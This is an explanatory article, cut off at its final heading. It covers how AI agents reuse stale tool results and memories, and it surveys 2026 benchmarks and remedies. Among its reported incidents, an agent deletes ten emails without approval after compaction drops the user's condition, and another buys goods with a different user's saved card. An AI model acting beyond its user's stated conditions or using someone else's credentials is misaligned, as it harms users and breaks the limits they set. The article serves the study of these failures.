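# When an AI agent can safely reuse a tool result, a memory or a permission from an earlier task

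## How tool results become an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage orders. In much of this work, the agent gathers information by looking up a price, opening a file or running a test. It often reuses the result, perhaps minutes later in the same task or weeks later in a task for someone else. This is usually fine, but a result that was correct and good enough for the first decision can mislead the second, because time has passed or because the second decision needs more than the first did. This can happen without false data or an attacker. Researchers disagree about which old results an agent may still use and who or what should decide. The same questions arise for permissions that a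 user gave in an earlier task and lessons that an agent drew from one.

### How an agent works

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model. The next prompt must therefore include whatever the next call needs. In an agent, the harness puts that information there. The harness is the code around the model that builds prompts, runs programs and stores data. The model's context window is the text it can read when it makes a decision. Engineers measure the window's maximum size in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word.

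*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model generates text until it needs something from outside. It then writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a program and its inputs. The harness intercepts this text, runs the program and appends the tool result, the data the program returns, to the context window. The model continues with the result in its context window, and either calls another tool or finishes.

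Suppose a shop uses an agent to run its website. At 09:00 the manager asks whether to keep a certain kettle on sale. The agent calls the stock tool for that kettle at the Leeds warehouse, and the tool returns 142. That is plenty, so the kettle stays on the site. The tool returned only a number, and the facts needed to interpret it are elsewhere. The product and warehouse are in the tool call, the time is on the harness's clock, and the reason for asking is in the manager's message. The harness's settings determine which account made the request and whether it went to the live database or a test copy.

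Agents reuse tool results partly because calling a tool again takes time and money. In *ToolCaching*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) put a typical web search at 700 to 2,000 milliseconds and about $5 per thousand calls. They also found that over 40% of tool calls in one dataset of film recommendations repeated an earlier call. For example, if a user asks for the top five films and then for the top five science fiction films, the agent may well fetch the same film's details twice.

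The other reason is that some facts can no longer be looked up. No stock tool will return what a customer asked for last week. An agent that never reused anything would avoid relying on old results, but it would be much less useful. On a benchmark of related coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues' agent solved 64.6% with memory of the project and 44.4% without. They were testing their own system, but the best rival memory system reached 59.6%, so most of the gain comes from having a memory at all. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, cites a larger gap from another benchmark, where tasks in later sessions depend on earlier ones. Completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context window alone replaced an active memory.

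### Where the result goes next

A tool result first sits in the context window in full, right after the call that produced it. For the Anthropic tutorial *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight long synthetic review articles on organisms used in ageing research. By the end, the window held about 335,000 tokens, 96% of them from file contents. Models recall details less reliably from very full windows, so harnesses start removing text well before the window reaches its limit.

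The simplest method is to delete old tool results. *Context editing*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a version that by default starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. Developers can also have it delete the inputs to the old calls. The shop's agent has to check the stock again if it no longer has the number, but clearing leaves the model's own earlier comments in place. If the model wrote "142 in stock, keep the listing" at 09:00, the number is still in the prompt after the result is deleted.

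A more drastic method is compaction, in which a language model writes a summary of the window and the summary replaces the original. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary omits does not reach the model for the rest of that session. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens and that two runs may keep different information.

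In a second run of the ageing task, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything the agent had read. The agent ran two searches and wrote its final answer without reopening any articles. Isabella He checked the summary for three main facts and three values from appendix tables, and found all three facts but none of the values. However, the check was a plain text search that looked only for "18" for the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, so a summary that kept the 18 days but lost the conditions would have passed. A similar loss occurred in a smaller demonstration in the same tutorial, where "18-day median lifespan at 20°C" became "18-day median" in the resulting table. These worms live longer in the cold, so anyone comparing experiments needs to know the temperature.

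The time when an agent read a result is at least as easy to lose. Anthropic's default instructions for one version of compaction cover the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and user preferences, but not when the agent read each result. The sample summary in the documentation includes the line "Test coverage at 67%", with no date or code version. Anthropic does say that this method is less suited to tasks that depend on the exact state of many variables.

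Summaries can also drop the user's reasons and conditions. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary left out a user's condition on an email clean-up and described the job as deleting promotional and spam messages. When the user told the agent to carry on, it deleted ten emails without approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that on that paper's test suite the summaries kept an average of only 17% of user constraints. Goals and progress are lost less often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests this is because the agent can recover them by re-reading its files, whereas a rule that the user typed exists only in the conversation. The same is probably true of the time of a stock check, unless the harness logs it. The model cannot notice what is missing, because, according to *Beyond Compaction*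 (2026), the errors are not detectable from the shortened text alone.

Some results don't depend on a summary because the harness keeps them in a cache, which stores each result under the request that produced it and returns a copy when the same request comes in again. Zhai and colleagues don't cache commands, such as sending a message, and they give other results a default lifetime of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computations and an hour for static knowledge. A language model sorts requests into these classes with nearly 90% accuracy. The cache therefore preserves the query well but tracks age only crudely. If the model misclassified the kettle count as static knowledge, the agent could receive "142" for an hour as though it were fresh. The cache doesn't compare the purposes of requests, and it compares accounts and databases only if the developer included them in the request.

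The longest-lasting copy of a tool result is usually in a memory store, a set of records saved from earlier tasks. The harness or the model later retrieves some of these records into the context window. The writer is the component that saves records, and the reader is the model that later acts on them. The same model may fill both roles at different times. For example, when a developer switches on Anthropic's memory tool, the model receives instructions to look through its memory directory before doing anything else, and to record its progress because the context window might be reset at any moment.

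Du writes the arrangement as two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

In the first, the model π picks an action a_t from the current input x_t, the goals g_t and whatever the retrieval step R finds in the memory M_t. In the second, the update step U produces the next version of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o_t and any reward r_t. U adds, merges, shortens and deletes entries. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the resulting record is "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The record leaves out the dates and the fact that the preference was inferred from three corrections. That hardly matters for a date format, but the same treatment could turn the kettle count into "the shop has plenty of kettles".

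The memory writer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the reader will need. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical scenes, is designed so that the writer works from what the agent sees and does, without access to the later instruction. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that merging records can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action requires, while the merged memory still scores well on tests of recall.

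Sources and degrees of certainty disappear too. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests for cases in which a suggestion or an uncertain report enters memory and comes out as an unqualified fact about the user. According to Shah and Kathrotia, this occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In principle, better instructions can help memory writers keep more of this information. The writer in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) must state the situation in which each entry applies and choose who may read it: everyone, one user, one agent, or one user on one agent. However, it does not have to record the time.

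Models can perform worse when they use information without knowing which environment it describes. Zhang and colleagues gave models documentation for a programming library, sometimes for the version in use and sometimes for other versions. The models passed 75.6% of tasks with the Torch library when the documentation matched the version in use, 71.1% when they had none, and 37.8% when it accurately described a different version.

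The last place is a note to another agent. An agent often gives parts of a large job to sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context window and, as *Slipstream* (2026) describes, returns shorter results. In the shop, the agent that checked the stock might tell a sales agent "kettles: 142 in stock". The sales agent hasn't seen the tool call, the clock or the manager's question. Unless the note includes them, the sales agent would have to ask or look again.

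### Trace and state

All of these copies come from the trace, the record of what an agent did and saw during a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines it as a first observation followed by reasoning, actions and further observations in time order. State is what is currently true of the things a decision depends on. The trace of the stock check will always contain the figure 142, even if the state, the actual number of kettles in Leeds, changes.

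*The Trace Is the State* (2026) studies teams of agents that communicate only through text. A complete log of that text is enough to restart their work exactly from any point, provided it contains everything that affects what happens next. The paper's guarantee does not cover decisions that depend on an outside world that text cannot restore, such as a warehouse. Real logs are also often incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

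Most agents nevertheless have to work out the state from the trace. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that keeps the records it has read in a separate ledger, which the model sees at every turn. After the agent changes something, the ledger stays the same until the agent reads the record again. The harness also uses the ledger to block actions that break company policy. In the airline and retail tests, success on a single attempt rose with all three models in the main comparison. In the telecom test it fell with all three, in the worst case from 90.8% to 76.5%, although two of them became more consistent over four attempts. Telecom was the only test in which the simulated user could also change the shared data. Such changes leave the ledger out of date, which may partly explain the drop.

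In the shop, customers change the stock. Suppose they buy 20 kettles an hour and no delivery arrives. The warehouse holds 142 − 20t kettles t hours after the morning count, so at 13:00, four hours later, it holds 62. The agent can still rely on the morning count to keep the kettle on the website until the stock runs out shortly after 16:00. But it can't use that count to promise 100 kettles to a hotel that phones at 13:00, because the stock fell below 100 after 11:06.

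The record "142 at 09:00" is true throughout, so checking its accuracy would find no error. Its use validity, meaning whether a true record may support the decision at hand, differs between the two decisions. An agent that has the time of the count and the rate of sales can do this subtraction itself. If the record is only "142 in stock", the agent cannot tell whether the count is four hours or four weeks old.

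## Why a true record can be the wrong basis for a decision

The kettle count is a simple case of a problem that several research groups described in 2026. They disagree about the remedy, but they all accept that an agent can go wrong by relying on a true record. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that checks a software library before publishing it. The library passes, and the agent saves this verdict. Twenty-two sessions later, the user passes on a notice that a certain signing key is no longer valid. The library depends on that key through another component, so it would now fail the check, but the notice names only the key. When the user later asks for the library again, the agent finds the old verdict and publishes it without checking again.

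### Accuracy, origin and use

*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between a record's accuracy, its origin and its use validity. In the shop, an agent could confirm that the morning count was accurate and came from the right warehouse, account and database, and still be wrong to promise the hotel 100 kettles.

The three answers draw on some of the same facts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, lists each memory's source alongside the period for which the memory holds and its conflicts with other memories. A good account of a record's origin therefore contains much of what an agent needs to judge whether to use the record, but something still has to compare those details with the decision.

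### Five validity conditions

A true record can support a decision only if its validity conditions also hold. These are other facts about time, premises, owner, purpose and meaning.

- Time: the record must still be current. One scenario in Hu and Ramachandran's *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) has a stored note that puts a meeting in Room A, although the calendar now shows Room B.
- Premises: whatever the record rests on must still hold. In *STALE*, by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning bike commutes.
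- Owner: the record must belong to the person the agent is serving. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, saw an agent buy the earbuds its user wanted with another user's saved card. The run passed all nine of the task's automatic tests.
- Purpose: the record must suit the question. A patient's old medication times are the wrong answer to "when do I take it now?", but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, point out that an agent needs them to explain how the timing has changed.
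- Meaning: the words must mean the same thing both times. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe a user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and applies it to another user, who means the calendar year.

More than one condition can fail at once. The user's broken leg removes the premise that they can cycle, and timing matters too, because they may cycle again in the spring.

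Wang and colleagues call a record admissible when the rules allow its use for a given requester, purpose and time, whether or not it is relevant. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a model therefore identifies the type of task and whom the answer concerns before it assesses individual memories. A memory writer can't determine in advance whether a record is admissible by marking it "valid".

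Yang and colleagues measured how often conventions stored for one user spoil another user's results. They wrote conventions that were reasonable for the first user, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, then gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o a related task from someone else. They used only tasks that the agent got right without the stored convention. With the convention, the output changed in 57 to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers deliberately paired conventions with tasks they might affect, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

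### Two notebooks with the same result

In most of these cases, one more fact is enough to reveal the problem. In scientific work, however, the facts that determine how someone may use a result are often spread across a long record of plans, measurements and earlier analyses. Pan and Chen built SciValidityBench, released in October 2026, to test whether models can combine these facts.

Their opening example is a pair of laboratory notebooks that both truthfully report p = 0.03. This means that if there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would turn up 3% of the time. In one notebook, the researcher preregistered the test, fixing the outcome, the sample size and the rule for stopping before seeing any data. In the other, the researcher inspected twenty outcomes and stopped after one of them crossed the threshold for statistical significance. If there is no real effect on any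 of the twenty, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

The FDA, the US regulator of medicines, warns drug companies about this in its guidance on clinical trials with several outcomes. In a podcast about the guidance, the FDA compares the problem to the weather. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one of the days is close to 20%.

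The first notebook can therefore support a claim, while the second only suggests something to test again with new data. An agent that searches its memory for the result finds the correct figure in both cases, but it can't tell from the figure alone which notebook the figure came from.

### How SciValidityBench defines a valid decision

The benchmark contains 64 task specifications. Each one, written τ, is a program that can generate many versions of a laboratory history. Pan and Chen call each version a world, w. The model may see only the public events in that world, E_pub(w). Two equations then define a valid decision:

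G_τ(w) = C_τ(E_pub(w))

U(â, w, τ) = 1 if â = O_τ(G_τ(w)), and 0 otherwise

The compiler C_τ is an ordinary program that derives the governing state G_τ from the public events. This state consists of the facts that determine what the evidence may support. The oracle O_τ is another program that reads the state and selects the valid action from a fixed list. If the model's choice â matches that action, the use validity score U is 1. The model gets no credit for recalling the p-value correctly if it picks the wrong action.

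The compiling software, SciStateForge, sorts the events in each history into seven types, such as making a plan, running an experiment and looking at data, and then derives the relations between them. Suppose a researcher locks the analysis plan at step 4 and first looks at the outcome at step 6. SciStateForge compares the step numbers and labels the access "post-lock". The model still has to choose the action, and the valid one is to treat the analysis as confirmatory. In the paired world, the researcher looks at the outcome at step 2, before locking the plan at step 4, so the label becomes "early-access" and the analysis counts only as exploratory.

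The tasks fall into five modules, set in six fields that include machine learning, clinical research and bioinformatics.

| Module | Tasks | What decides the valid action |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential Ledger | 24 | Whether the researcher planned the test in advance or picked the result from several |
| Blind Memory | 8 | Whether the researcher saw the outcome before locking the plan |
| Construct Drift | 12 | Whether two measurements with the same name measure the same thing |
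| Absence Algebra | 12 | Whether a blank means no attempt, a failed instrument, a case lost from view or a true zero |
| Sunk Cost | 8 | Future payoffs only, however much the project has already cost |

The two notebooks belong to Inferential Ledger. The modules mostly concern premises, purpose and meaning. None focuses on a record that belongs to someone else, or on a measurement that was right last month but is wrong now.

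### What the models got right

Pan and Chen tested four open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and gave each the histories in five forms. One was the raw list of events. Another was a generic event graph, which includes every event and links them by order and by the objects they mention. Two forms contained SciStateForge's compiled state, one as a flat list and the other as a structured ledger. The fifth contained up to five relevant pieces of the history, selected by keyword search. Each model made 640 decisions with each form.

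| Model | Raw events (% valid) | Event graph (% valid) | Flat list (% valid) | Ledger (% valid) | Gain, ledger over graph (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8 | 79.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 18.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.3 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 11.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 48.0 | 47.8 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 9.2 |

All four models gained between 9.2 and 18.8 percentage points, clearly above zero in each case. Turning the history into a graph made little difference by itself compared with the raw events. In 22 tasks, the compiled state contained a value that matched a permitted answer, so a model could have scored by copying it. Without those tasks, the gains were 8.3 to 14.8 points.

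To test whether the models needed SciStateForge's conclusions or just the relevant facts in one place, Pan and Chen gave them the facts without any derived relations, padded to the same length as the flat list. Qwen and Mistral scored about 19 points higher with the flat list than with the bare facts, Gemma scored about the same, and Phi scored 29.5 points lower. But Gemma and Phi did far better with the ledger than with the flat list. Adding up the differences shows that every model scored 19 to 25 points higher with the ledger than with the bare facts, so the conclusions do seem to help, provided the format suits the model.

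Most of the improvement came from certain kinds of task. In Blind Memory, all four models scored 50 or 51% with the raw events, even though they only had to identify which of two steps came first. With the ledger, Qwen and Gemma scored 100%, Phi 81% and Mistral 71%. But in Sunk Cost, the ledger made two models worse than they were with the event graph, with Qwen falling from 100% to 85% and Gemma from 75% to 59%. These tasks require ignoring past spending, which may be harder when a ledger sets it out neatly. Giving a model more information about a record's background can worsen its decisions when part of that background should have no influence.

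OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained between 47.0 and 48.6 points on newly generated histories, much more than the small models. No score can exceed 100%, so both must have scored 53% or less with the event graph, which is odd because the far smaller Qwen reached 79.4% with it. Pan and Chen publish only the differences for these two models. The new histories may have been harder, or the larger models may have handled the graph badly for some other reason. Until someone explains this, the result is weak evidence that stronger models benefit more.

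### Did the models use the governing state?

A model can choose the valid action by luck, or because it tends to give a certain answer. Pan and Chen therefore paired each world with another that had the same request and permitted answers but differed in one decisive value. The valid action should change with that value in most modules, but stay the same in Sunk Cost, where only past spending differs. With the ledger, Qwen's two answers changed or stayed the same as they should in 99.8% of pairs, Gemma's in 90.5%, Mistral's in 55.0% and Phi's in 36.1%. Phi chose the valid action in 57% of single worlds but in both worlds of only 27% of pairs, so its single-world score greatly overstated how well it followed the evidence.

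The pair test can also miss wrong answers, because a model that always repeats itself passes whenever the answer should stay the same. Phi's answers had the right relation in every Sunk Cost pair for this reason, but both answers were correct in only half of the pairs.

In the repair tests, Pan and Chen damaged the compiled state in one of six ways, for example by deleting the decisive entry, cutting a link or merging two separate objects. They either restored the damaged part exactly or made the same kind of edit somewhere irrelevant, which left the damage in place. If the models were only reacting to a change in the text, both edits should have helped equally. On average, the rate of valid decisions was 18.6 points higher after the exact repair than after the irrelevant edit. The difference varied widely between models. It was 32.8 points for Gemma, 26.9 for Qwen and 15.0 for Mistral, while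 Phi did 0.3 points worse after the exact repair.

The exact repair had almost no advantage in Inferential Ledger, the module with the two notebooks. The difference was zero for Qwen and Gemma and about two points at most for the others. Qwen chose the valid action in all of this module's tasks in the main experiment, so the undamaged entries may have been enough to identify it. The repair tests provide good evidence that three models used the compiled state in some modules, but they don't provide it for Inferential Ledger, which best illustrates the idea.

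### How far the results reach

The histories are artificial and very short, with 1,920 public events across 640 worlds, an average of three each. Keyword search barely changed the scores, which Pan and Chen take as a sign that retrieval can't replace compiled state. But a search that returns up to five pieces of a three-event history will often return all of it, so the comparison is weak evidence about searching a large memory store. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate spacecraft, uses the same kind of pairs with histories of 30 turns. In one pair, the histories differ in only one turn, which records either that a supply line was connected or that the connection was only planned, and the correct next action depends on which it was.

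A more serious limit is that Pan and Chen wrote both the rules for valid decisions and the compilers that apply them. Each compiler is built for a known type of decision and receives events that are already sorted. The experiment shows that models decide better when a program has done part of the reasoning. It doesn't show that any system could derive the same state from a real notebook, where someone might mention looking at the data only in passing, or not at all. Real agent logs may also lack the necessary facts. SciStateForge needs a record of whether the plan came before or after the look at the data, and the logs in the study that Shah and Kathrotia cite had no timestamps.

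Scientists might also dispute some of the rules. Testing many outcomes doesn't always rule out a firm conclusion, because trials can use statistical adjustments, which the FDA guidance covers. The simplest adjustment divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of outcomes. For twenty outcomes the threshold is 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.001 would meet it but one of 0.03 would not.

### Four views on what should decide

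Outside a benchmark, an agent has no oracle to identify the valid action, and researchers disagree about what should replace it. Some would let the model judge each record from details such as its date and source. Hu and Ramachandran found that this improved accuracy in all four sizes of model they tested. Others would have the agent check again before acting. Wang and colleagues, who studied the revoked key, describe this as safe but the most resource-intensive option. A third group would track dependencies, so that when a key or other premise fails, the harness can withdraw every verdict based on it. Still others would filter records by owner and purpose before the model reads them, so that another user's saved card never enters the context window.

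## Letting the model judge a labelled record

The first remedy is to store each record with its date, source and subject, and let the model decide whether to use it. If the kettle count included the time it was taken, the shop's agent could leave the kettle on the website but check the count again before promising 100 to the hotel, without a programmer having to write a rule for either case.

One argument for this view is that fixed rules handle conflicting records badly. A rule such as "use the newest record" works for a changed phone number, but *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against applying it everywhere because records conflict for different reasons. The user's situation may have changed, or the user may have corrected a mistake. Both records may also be right in different circumstances, as when someone picks cheap restaurants with friends and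 expensive ones with clients.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 cases in which stored records conflict although none is false, and the user's request leaves out the fact that would resolve the conflict. In one case, a user wants to file an insurance claim, but a written policy and a verbal exception call for different procedures, and nobody has confirmed that the exception is valid. A sensible agent might ask about the exception, explain both procedures or suggest getting the exception in writing. Fixed rules were not enough in these cases, because the best response depends on the particular conflict. But even when given all the relevant records, the five models in the study recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their advice or asked a useful question.

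### How much a date helps

The best evidence for this view comes from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), which tested models on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. A memory store that keeps everything will hold a sentence for each team, and these sentences match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. In the tests, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated sentence first 53% of the time.

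Murshed then compared two memory stores that always put the same current sentence first. One had deleted the outdated versions, while the other still returned them lower in the list of five records. The model received all five and answered the question.

| Model | Old versions deleted, no years shown (% correct) | Old versions kept, no years shown (% correct) | Old versions kept, years shown (% correct) |
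|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9 | 68.4 | 95.7 |

Adding the year to each record repaired nearly all of the damage. Without any records, the models got only 8.8% and 24.4% right, so they weren't answering from what they had learned in training.

When the records had no years, their order made a large difference. One method moved the newest of the best matches to the top of the list, and Qwen2.5-14B did 22.9 points worse with it than with the ordinary search. When Murshed reversed the order of the records, the same method did 13.9 points better. The model may have treated the last sentence as the most recent.

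The test is easy for a model that can read dates, because the correct record is always the one with the latest year. The kettle count is harder because there is only one record, and the agent has to decide whether it is too old.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested that decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already fetched a result and the user later asks a question the agent could answer from it. The subjects ranged from archives, which hardly change, to stock markets. Each conversation came in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions in which the judges clearly preferred either a new tool call or an answer from the old result.

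The score averages how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it reused the result when they preferred that. Guessing would score 50%, and without timestamps the models did about that well. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only slightly, though extra training on such decisions looked more promising. The models date from 2025, and the judges' preferences show what people expect an agent to do, which isn't quite the same as whether the fact had changed. Still, the result suggests that models are much worse at judging how quickly a fact goes out of date than at picking the later of two dates.

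The memory system also has to pass the date to the model. Murshed used 150 of the facts to test several memory systems that developers already use. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked most outdated facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks and put a current fact first only 34.7% of the time. This rose to 83.3% when the search used the marks. Another system, Mem0, returned no validity dates.

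### When the stale note looks newer

If models rely on labels, a misleading label should lead them to wrong answers. Hu and Ramachandran tested this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In 150 scenarios, the context window contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar, and a stale note that contradicted it. The model chose among three answers, and the researchers rotated their order so that a bias toward the first one couldn't affect the result. Without the note, every model was right at least 98% of the time.

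The researchers then made the note increasingly plausible across four levels, partly by making it look more recent. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain stale note (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19 | 48 | 43 | 63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0 | 43 | 45 | 72 |
| 4 billion | 0 | 9 | 83 | 93 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 2 | 94 | 100 |

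Compared with the smallest model, the 8-billion-parameter model did better on the plain note, which it never followed, and much worse on the most plausible one, which it always followed.

To find out which features of the note mattered, Hu and Ramachandran switched four of them on and off in all 16 combinations. The effect of a feature is

effect = (mean reliance in the 8 combinations with it) − (mean reliance in the 8 without it)

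where reliance is the share of answers that follow the stale note.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B (points) | 1.7B (points) | 4B (points) | 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the heading that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Put it before the current value | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

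The later date had the largest effect on the two bigger models. Making it one day later was enough, and adding more days made little difference. In a separate check, the bigger models read the dates correctly, so the label probably misled them because they understood and trusted it. A later date also made three of Meta's Llama models follow the note more often, by 53 points at 3 billion parameters and 41 at 8 billion, but by only 6 at 1 billion. The note's position had a less consistent effect. Putting the note first made the smallest Qwen model more likely to follow it, but not any of the Llama models.

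This may not be bad judgement, since a careful person might also believe a note dated Tuesday over a calendar entry dated Monday. The experiment mostly shows what happens when the date is wrong, and a date can be wrong without anyone forging it. Suppose the shop's agent counts the kettles at 09:00, and the harness saves a summary, "142 in stock", with a timestamp of 13:00. The stale count now looks newer than a stock check from 12:30. To avoid this, the harness has to record when someone observed the fact as well as when it saved the record.

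The bigger models did well when the labels were correct. The researchers also compared three conditions: the stale and current values without labels, both values with their dates and sources, and only the current value.

| Model size (parameters) | No labels (% correct) | Date and source (% correct) | Stale value removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 billion | 43 | 72 | 100 |
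| 4 billion | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Removing the stale value worked best at every model size, but the researchers already knew which value was stale. In practice, another program or model would have to identify it and would make mistakes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, labels came within five points of removing the value. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it made the models rely more on the stale note.

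All of this assumes that the current value is in the context window. In another 150 scenarios it was missing, and the models acted on the stale value 92 to 100% of the time. Nothing in the window showed that the value was out of date, and letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason at length before answering made no difference. A mathematical proof, discussed further under dependencies, shows that no model can spot certain stale verdicts from the window alone.

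### Changes that nobody announces

Often the window does contain the evidence, but only as a passing remark. The STALE benchmark by Chao and colleagues covers this case with 400 scenarios, each hidden in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, a later remark concerns the same fact as an earlier one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life undermines an assumption about another, as when the user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

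The researchers asked each model three questions per scenario. The first is direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact is still true, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as help planning this week's commute, that mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The scores below are averages over both halves of the benchmark.

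| System | Direct question (%) | False assumption (%) | Ordinary request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Google's Gemini-3.1-pro did best among the models without a special memory system. It usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but in most cases it still accepted the fact when a question assumed it was true. This is a serious problem for letting the model judge at the moment of use, because requests often contain users' assumptions.

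Better search wouldn't have fixed most of the failures that Chao and colleagues examined in detail. LightMem, a memory system that searches saved records, retrieved the newer remark for 67.8% of the ordinary requests, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases. Earlier, when the new remark arrived, the outdated memory was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of these memories needed an update.

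CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, moves the judgement to when new information arrives. It sorts memories into categories such as health, location and routine. When the user mentions a broken leg, a language model identifies which other categories the injury might affect and compares each old memory in them with the new information. The model then decides whether to keep the memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. When the user later asks for help, the model receives the active memories as facts and the stale ones only as history. If the request assumes that a stale memory is still true, CUPMem blocks that assumption.

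With the same GPT-4o-mini model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. A language model still makes the judgement, so CUPMem is partly evidence for trusting models. But the model's job is easier, because it sees the new fact and a possibly outdated one together and answers only one question about them. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests, where CUPMem scored well below Gemini-3.1-pro. CUPMem also costs about $0.37 per scenario and depends on a list of categories that the researchers wrote in advance. In a later test on 20 scenarios, *TRACE* (2026) found that CUPMem answered 49 of 60 questions correctly, counting one unfinished run as three wrong answers.

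Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are open to dispute. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect reasonable caution about drawing conclusions from a single remark.

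Sun and He (2026) published newer scores in August in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 short extracts from each history, and it scored 39.5%. This can't be compared directly with Gemini's 55.2% because Gemini had the full history, a different model graded the answers, and the extracts contained both the old and the new remark in only 58% of scenarios.

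Sun and He mainly wanted to check a draft answer before the user sees it. The obvious way is to list the draft's assumptions and compare each with the records. When they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 do this, it caught 88% of stale assumptions in answers to direct questions and all of them when the question stated the false assumption. For ordinary requests it caught only 38%, because the assumptions were never explicit in the draft. A list of weekend ideas for someone who has moved from Seattle to Austin can be full of places near Seattle without saying that the user lives there.

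Their solution works in the other direction, by listing what has changed in the user's life and testing the draft against each change. Together with the ordinary check, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 39.5% to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but without the extra search for changes, reached 69.2%, so most of the improvement came from checking the draft at all. However, the full version also rewrote 80% of answers in tests where nothing relevant had changed, mostly by adding questions to the user. A more restrained version rewrote only 3% and still scored 72.3%.

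### An outdated fact beside its replacement

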